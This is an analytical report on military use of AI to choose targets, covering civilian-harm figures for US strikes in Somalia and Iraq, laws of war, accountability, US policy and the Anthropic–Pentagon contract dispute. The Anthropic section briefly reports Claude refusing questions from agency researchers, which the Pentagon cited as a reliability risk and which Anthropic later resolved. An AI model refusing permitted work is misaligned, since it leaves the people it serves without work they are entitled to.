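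A supplier could advertise this result as a 50 per cent reduction in harm per strike, although total harm rose by 50 per cent, as a critic could point out. Harm per strike is more useful for judging how carefully a force chooses and carries out its attacks, while total harm is closer to what the population experiences. A full judgement would also consider what the extra strikes achieved. They might replace artillery fire that would have killed more people, or they might hit minor targets that nobody would otherwise have attacked.

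Average civilian deaths per strike can also fall without any strike becoming safer. Suppose the original 100 strikes all hit towns and kill 20 civilians, and AI lets the force add 200 strikes on vehicles in open desert, which kill 2 civilians in total. Deaths per strike fall from 0.20 to 0.07, although the strikes on towns are as deadly as before. A fair comparison has to match strikes by surroundings and type of target.

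### US strikes in Somalia

The main attempt to measure the effect on civilians is an analysis of US strikes in Somalia that Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026. According to the Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven reached Somalia's Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. The analysis uses Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces to compare the two years before that date with the two years after. The table gives the figures reported by Bot Mutiny, with deaths per strike calculated from them.

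| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than the earlier strikes did. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

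The evidence that individual strikes became more harmful is weaker. The rise from 1 in 7 of the earlier strikes (about 9) to 1 in 5 of the later ones (about 31) is based on so few cases that it could easily be due to chance.

Other changes in 2017 could explain the increase without any contribution from AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began to rely more on private contractors. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed to the increase.

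Airwars' records could help test this explanation, because some of the strikes in the "before" period took place under the looser rules. If strikes and deaths were already rising between the rule change and December 2017, Maven cannot have started the rise.

It is also uncertain how much US forces used Maven in the "after" period. The number of strikes it supported is classified, and analysts in Somalia reportedly soon stopped using the first version. The analysis therefore compares the periods before and after the software became available, but the software may not have affected many strikes immediately.

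Later US strikes in Somalia also suggest that presidents' decisions affected the number of strikes much more than software did. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. The number fell under Biden while Maven was spreading through the US military. An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, summarised in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, reviewed 884 air operations in four countries and linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise strikes and how much harm they may accept. Like The Nation, it used Airwars' data, so it does not independently confirm the Somalia counts.

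The casualty counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair. The November analysis has at least 104 deaths in only four years, so it seems to include incidents with weaker evidence. Including them would distort the comparison only if reporting was more complete in one period than in the other. A rise in media attention after 2017, for example, could make the increase look larger than it was.

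US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. Yet The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that US Africa Command logged seven reports of attacks by American and allied forces in the first half of 2019. The attacks allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The command publicly acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is justified, but the figures do not rule out a benefit. If looser rules had doubled the deaths per strike and Maven had then prevented a third of those deaths, the average would still have risen by about a third, as it did.

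### The strikes in Iraq in February 2024

AI's role is hard to establish even in a single strike, as one death in Iraq shows. On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats".

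One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. His brother said the munition hit a parked car a few metres from him. The Pentagon sent the family a condolence letter in January 2025 and later acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), based on a joint investigation with The Independent, identified al-Rawi as that casualty.

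A Central Command spokesperson told the journalists that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", but also said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. Airwars sees an apparent contradiction. Both statements could be true if the investigators had no record of AI use to examine, but the first would then be very weak evidence that AI played no part. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

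Moore's remark does not prove that software selected the car either, because she was describing the whole operation. Even if a detector flagged the car, it may have been a valid target, and the fatal mistake may have been overlooking the man beside it. An investigator would need to know what the software did at each step. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

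### Records needed for a real comparison

Researchers would need the details in the table, most of which the military probably holds. An "AI used" box on each strike report would not be enough. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. If almost every strike draws on such a product, nearly every box will be ticked.

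| Record | What it would help establish | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and versions used at each step | What AI contributed to the strike | Military commands, the NGA and Palantir |
| Rejected nominations and cancelled strikes | Harm that the software helped prevent | Military commands |
| Rules in force, target type, weapon and surroundings | Which strikes are comparable | Military commands |
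| Civilian deaths and injuries | The actual harm | Military investigators, hospitals, relatives and groups such as Airwars |

A study of completed strikes alone would miss the best results, which are attacks cancelled because software found civilians. If software finds a family in a building and the commander calls off the attack, nobody dies, but there is no strike for the study to count.

The US military has recently made it harder to collect the casualty data. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department stopped funding a platform for managing records of civilian harm, which had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Launches Airstrike in Somalia During Helicopter Raid Against al-Shabaab*. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said that Central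 Command had one active civilian casualty investigation after using 13,629 munitions in Iran, and that it had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept reported that Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in that war by July.

The Pentagon sends Congress a yearly count of civilian casualties, which is more than most countries publish. It acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in Yemen in 2025, all from three incidents. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that Airwars had referred all three to the military and had counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents during the campaign. The military relied on intelligence, imagery and public reporting without visiting the sites or interviewing anyone, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year,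 Pentagon says*. Images do not always show people killed inside buildings, so this method may undercount deaths.

The official yearly totals of civilian deaths are a poor measure of AI's effect because they mainly follow how much bombing the United States did. They fell from nearly 500 in 2017 to two in 2024, while Maven spread through the US military, then rose to 153 in 2025. CBS News links the fall to the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the rise to the Yemen campaign.

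The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will know whether AI helps or hurts until the military runs empirical studies of civilian harm. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, researchers would need about 900 strikes with AI and 900 similar ones without it. The Iran campaign was large enough, but if staff used Maven for nearly every target, there may be too few strikes without it for comparison.

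The military could still test its protective tools on past cases. Testers could run the tools on target folders from strikes known to have killed civilians, mixed with folders from strikes that did not, using only the data available at the time. They could count how many of the mistakes the tools flagged and how many false alarms the tools raised. The inspector general's staff can read classified files, so they could check the results independently while keeping individual strikes secret.

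## Law, policy and the dispute over human control

The laws of war apply to each attack separately, so a commander has the same legal duties whether or not AI makes strikes safer on average. No treaty deals specifically with software that helps people choose targets, but the general rules still apply. The most demanding rule for a commander who relies on such software is the duty to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

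### How far a commander may rely on software

When Britain and several other states ratified Additional Protocol I, they declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. A commander therefore doesn't have to wait for certainty, and may consider that a launcher is about to move or that troops are under fire. It is much harder to argue that a half-hour check of a building was impracticable if the building had been on the target list for years.

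Courts judge commanders by what they knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet forces were about to pursue him there. The same reasoning can protect a commander who strikes a school because of bad intelligence, including wrong output from an AI system.

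It is less help to a commander who had reason to doubt the output and time to check it. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected an attack to do to civilians. Under a similar test, a commander who knows that 198 of a detector's 288 launcher flags are wrong cannot reasonably strike on a flag alone. The position of a commander who never asked for the error rate is less clear, but not having been told is a weak defence if testers had the figure.

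Human Rights Watch makes a stricter argument in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations. It argues that attackers can meet their duties to verify targets and limit harm only if they can foresee how their tools will perform. In its view, an attack that relies on a system breaks the rules if nobody has established how that system behaves in the conditions of its use, even if no civilian dies, and withdrawing the system after it fails is not enough.

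This argument is convincing for a system that fires a weapon. With decision support, a commander who knows little about the software can compensate by checking its suggestion against other sources, as with a tip from an unknown informant. The decision has to depend more on other evidence when less is known about the tool.

None of these rules explicitly limits the use of AI in the steps before approval. They set out what the people who plan and decide on an attack must verify and weigh, but let armed forces choose how to search for targets. Staff may use software to find, label and rank every site in a country, provided that people still do what the law requires before a strike.

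Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, "means or method of warfare". The United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that ranks targets is a means or method of warfare. Such a program injures nobody by itself, but it can influence whom a force attacks. A state that decides the program is neither can put it into service without this review.

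### Who answers for a wrong strike

At Minab, an analyst's note never reached the main database, staff nominated the site, lawyers cleared it, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. Each of these people relied on someone else's work. When software also links the records and ranks the targets, its developers and the officials who chose its settings also contribute to the error.

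Criminal law deals badly with this kind of failure because the main war crimes require intent. The problem predates AI. In October 2015, a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, although the hospital was on the no-strike list. The military took administrative action against 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the term "war crime" usually applies to intentional acts, and investigators had found a series of mistakes.

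Reliance on AI could make such cases harder to prosecute, because an officer who trusted a tool that was usually right can more easily claim an honest mistake. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness could be enough for some crimes against civilians. That standard might cover a commander who ignored a warning about the target he struck. But the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and the United States is not a party to it.

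Commanders can also be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is of little use when the subordinates made an honest mistake, because they then committed no crime.

In principle, a state is easier to hold responsible than an individual. It answers for what its armed forces do and owes compensation if they break the law, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But someone still has to prove the violation, and the evidence may not exist. Central Command could not establish whether AI had helped find the target for the 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

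Suing the supplier is also difficult. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected contractors from some claims over military equipment built to reasonably precise government specifications. It is less clear how that protection applies to software that a company designs itself and updates every few weeks.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name an accountable person in advance for every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Investigators would then know whom to question first. But an officer who has 15 seconds per target and cannot open the underlying reports would mostly take the blame for other people's decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.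 The proposal is fair only if the named officer can see the evidence and stop the strike.

### Directive 3000.09 and its limits

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a human in the loop. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, with exemptions for some purposes, such as defending a ship against incoming missiles.

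The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. US diplomats explained in 2018 that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. A crew defending its ship may have time only to switch a system on, while planners of a strike on a fuel depot have weeks. This flexibility makes it hard to show that a unit has fallen short of the standard. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

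Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover decision support at all. This is largely right, but the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that cue potential targets to an operator or prioritize them. Software that highlights an incoming aircraft on a missile battery's screen can therefore fall under the directive as part of the weapon. Maven, which ranks targets on a headquarters map, falls outside it because it is not part of any weapon, although it can influence far more strikes.

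The gap arises from assuming that a person who picks the target also exercises judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a "flawed presumption", because the software shapes the choice before the person sees it. An officer who rejects three of ten suggested targets has exercised some judgement but has not considered the sites the software ranked too low to display.

Besides a named officer, they would add three things to the directive: careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, readable records of the model's reasoning, and a mandatory legal review of decision-support software. The legal review is the easiest to justify, since lawyers do it once for each system and again after major changes. Reviewing every target at every stage would take much more time. If there were four stages and each review took 15 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets would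 take 1,000 hours. The repeated reviews would also achieve little if reviewers at every stage used the same record.

Knowing how a language model reasoned would help investigators, but the explanation a model writes does not always match how it reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise this and want the Pentagon to buy only models whose explanations do match, which developers may not currently be able to guarantee. A log of which records the model retrieved, and which of them the officer opened, is less ambitious and more reliable.

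In the summer of 2026, the Arms Control Association still treated the 2023 version of the directive as current. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress, though the 2024 defence act requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days. The 2026 defence act requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before that framework is ready.

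### What the Senate committee wants to put into law

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The draft includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the base text. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

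The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also set more specific requirements, according to the Arms Control Association.

| Subject | Requirement in the Senate draft |
|---|---|
| Supervision | Human operators can supervise the system and receive adequate data to monitor it |
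| Intervention | Operators can intervene, stop the system or take manual control |
| Records | The system keeps the data and logic it used to select targets |
| Testing | The Pentagon's independent testing office ensures that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts |
| Incidents | A repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

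The requirements on supervision and intervention seem to be written for weapons. An operator needs a way to stop a drone that is flying towards the wrong vehicle, but a system that only produces a ranked list already lets the operator "take manual control", because the operator can ignore the list. Maven, as it reportedly operated at the time of the Minab strike, might have met both requirements, since people supervised it and could reject any target. The draft does not appear to require evidence from outside the software before someone approves a target, or to set a minimum time for checking it.

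The requirement to keep records would matter more for decision support. If the system had to store the data and logic behind each nomination, investigators could establish whether the software proposed a site or only ranked or displayed it. They could establish what the approving officer examined only if the system logged that too.

The testing requirement depends on an office that has lost much of its staff and faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. An incident repository has better prospects. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House version would also create a programme to report and fix AI failures across the department. The Senate version includes near misses, which is valuable because a target that an analyst rejects at the last minute can reveal the same fault as a fatal strike.

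The nuclear ban would cover the decision to launch but not the choice of nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to cover in a separate bill. It also would not stop AI from wrongly reporting an attack to a president who then orders a launch in response.

The bill's progress has had little to do with AI. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on it because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Eight days later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212. Most House Democrats voted against it, also because of the war, and the House had tied the bill to a contested law on voter identification (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

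Committee staff then began negotiating a compromise without a Senate vote. In November Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the year's defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the text late that month. A Pentagon memo of 3 December mentions plans to work with Congress that month on powers for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Congress had apparently not passed a final version by then, so none of the Senate's AI rules was law.

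If Congress does not enact the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that work would then restart under Democratic committee chairs, because Democrats won both houses in November. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the AI rules he helped write could well return, although President Trump could still veto them.

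### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has also argued with a supplier, Anthropic, over whether a contract can limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides later failed to agree on terms for its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, and the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

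On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep the company's products out of its own work and that of its contractors. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may compromise a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
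| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two judges to one (25 September 2026) |
| Current effect | A permanent injunction blocks it | It remains in force |

The Pentagon's best argument concerns reliability, since a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will refuse to do, whatever the reason. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon cited Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a possible military operation that Anthropic considered a breach of its terms of use. It feared that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. The court's majority found this fear reasonable and ruled that the law does not require a hostile motive.

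Anthropic denies that it is the kind of risk Congress had in mind. In its petition of 13 October, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. It also objects that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the procedure but considered the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

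The Pentagon's evidence has weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, points out that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The military also kept using Claude for months after calling the risk urgent. This makes the claim of urgency less convincing, though an armed force at war may need time to replace a tool safely.

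The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The appeals court found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks.

Anthropic's two conditions would have let the military use Claude to help build target lists, as long as a person decided whether to strike. The case is therefore about who may limit military AI, and neither court had to decide how thoroughly people must check its output. The outcome also shows that a supplier can achieve little alone, since the Pentagon has replaced Claude with other companies' models and Anthropic's conditions no longer restrict what it does.

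The dispute was still open in late November. On 18 November the Trump administration asked the appeals court not to rehear the case with all its judges (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Requests for such a rehearing rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities related to Anthropic, and says it has since stopped using the company's products. Its contractors have to remove them only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

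### United Nations talks and voluntary declarations

In June 2026 governments, companies and civil society groups met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI, which the UN General Assembly had called for in resolution 80/58. These talks were broader than the UN's long-running negotiations on autonomous weapons because they also covered decision support. They could not make binding rules. General Assembly resolutions are not binding either, so a large majority for one shows political support but does not oblige any armed force to change its practice.

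Human Rights Watch wanted the exchanges to focus on the uses most dangerous to civilians, and to discuss prohibitions as well as how the duty to take precautions applies to AI. It also complained that earlier declarations use the vague term "responsibility", which could obscure duties that states already have. This criticism is fair for much of the declarations' language, though some commitments are more specific.

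| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I and customary law | States, and individuals who commit war crimes | Yes, through the duties of those who plan and decide on attacks |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, until it changes the directive | Only functions that form part of a weapon |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Nobody | Yes |
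| Outcomes of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (since 2023) | Nobody | Yes |
| Paris Declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons (2025) | Nobody | Mainly concerns weapons |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 | Nobody | Yes, as a subject for talks |

The Political Declaration, which the United States launched, expressly counts decision-support systems as military AI. States that endorse it agree that people who use or approve such systems should have enough training to understand their limits and reduce automation bias. On this point, the declaration covers more than the Pentagon's directive, though only the directive is binding. No court can enforce the declaration, but a government can still use it to ask an ally how it trains its targeting staff.

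Civilian AI laws do not fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems exclusively for military use. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not fill it either. If the treaty covered only weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, a state could comply by having someone approve each strike, however quickly.

### What approval has to include

Most participants in the debate accept that people should decide on the use of force and that existing law applies. They disagree about what a person has to do before approving a strike.

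The Pentagon holds that humans already make the decisions and that existing law covers every strike, whichever tool helped to find the target. The strongest argument for adding no new rules is that circumstances vary too much for a fixed procedure. If a launcher will fire at a base in five minutes, a rule that requires a ten-minute check could kill the people on the base. The legal standard of feasibility allows for such cases, but a detailed statute might not. A rule written for the software of 2026 could also be out of date within two years. However, outsiders can't tell how much verification took place under the current approach, and at Minab the existing procedure failed even though the target was not time-sensitive.

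Legislators who want to codify human judgement can reply that a directive may not outlast the secretary who signs it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Senator Mark Kelly's provision as ensuring that humans keep authority over lethal force. A statute would also bind the next administration, and records and incident reports would give Congress something to examine. None of this has to slow a strike. But if the law leaves "appropriate" undefined, a future secretary could still decide that a few seconds of human judgement are appropriate.

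The ICRC and Human Rights Watch emphasise that the law requires a judgement about whether civilian harm would be excessive, which means comparing lives with military advantage, although the two have no common unit. A model can estimate that a strike would kill eight people, but the estimate does not settle whether eight is too many. Human Rights Watch adds that an officer who cannot test the software's description of a site ends up applying the law to that description, even if it is wrong. Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably. For decision-support systems, it wants people to keep making the legal judgements.

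Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The scope of the moratorium depends on what "basis" means. If it means the only basis, Israel's official rules for Lavender and Gospel already comply, and the moratorium would add little to existing rules except outside pressure to follow them. If it means any part of the basis, a force could not strike a launcher that an AI detector had found, even after an analyst and a radar had confirmed it. Militaries would then have to give up tools that can also protect civilians.

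Other critics argue that a system with nominal approval is an autonomous weapon in practice. The approving officer decides nothing if a force could use a 20-second timer instead and still strike the same targets. The classification matters because autonomous weapons usually need senior approval under Directive 3000.09 and were one of the two uses that Anthropic refused. Classifying a system is difficult because the same software could be decision support on a quiet day and an autonomous weapon on a busy one. A force could find out which by inserting deliberately wrong nominations and counting how many its officers reject. Without such counts, critics and officials often cannot settle the question.

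There is disagreement over whether officers must independently verify the software's target nominations. An officer can confirm that a nomination has the right format, matches the commander's priorities and lies outside the no-strike list without learning anything new about the site. The wording of the law favours independent verification, since "everything feasible to verify" is hard to reconcile with accepting the software's output when another source is available. Verification does not always have to come from a person. A second sensor with different weaknesses may be a better check than a tired analyst looking at the same image, though people still have to make the legal judgement.

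Human Rights Watch accepts that what is feasible depends on circumstances, but argues that an attacker whose own use of AI creates time pressure cannot use that pressure as an excuse. Suppose a headquarters has 20 analysts who each work ten hours a day, and a list of 1,000 targets. If it strikes them all after one day of checks, each target gets 12 minutes of analyst time. If it spreads the checks over five days, each gets an hour. By this argument, a commander who chose the one-day schedule could not claim that there was no time for the longer check.

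Speed, however, has military value. A sudden first strike can destroy missiles that would otherwise kill soldiers and civilians, and the accepted meaning of "feasible" includes military considerations. No international court appears to have ruled on how far this reasoning extends to AI-assisted targeting. It is persuasive for launchers, aircraft and commanders that could escape or strike back within hours, but much less so for a warehouse that could still be struck on the fifth day.
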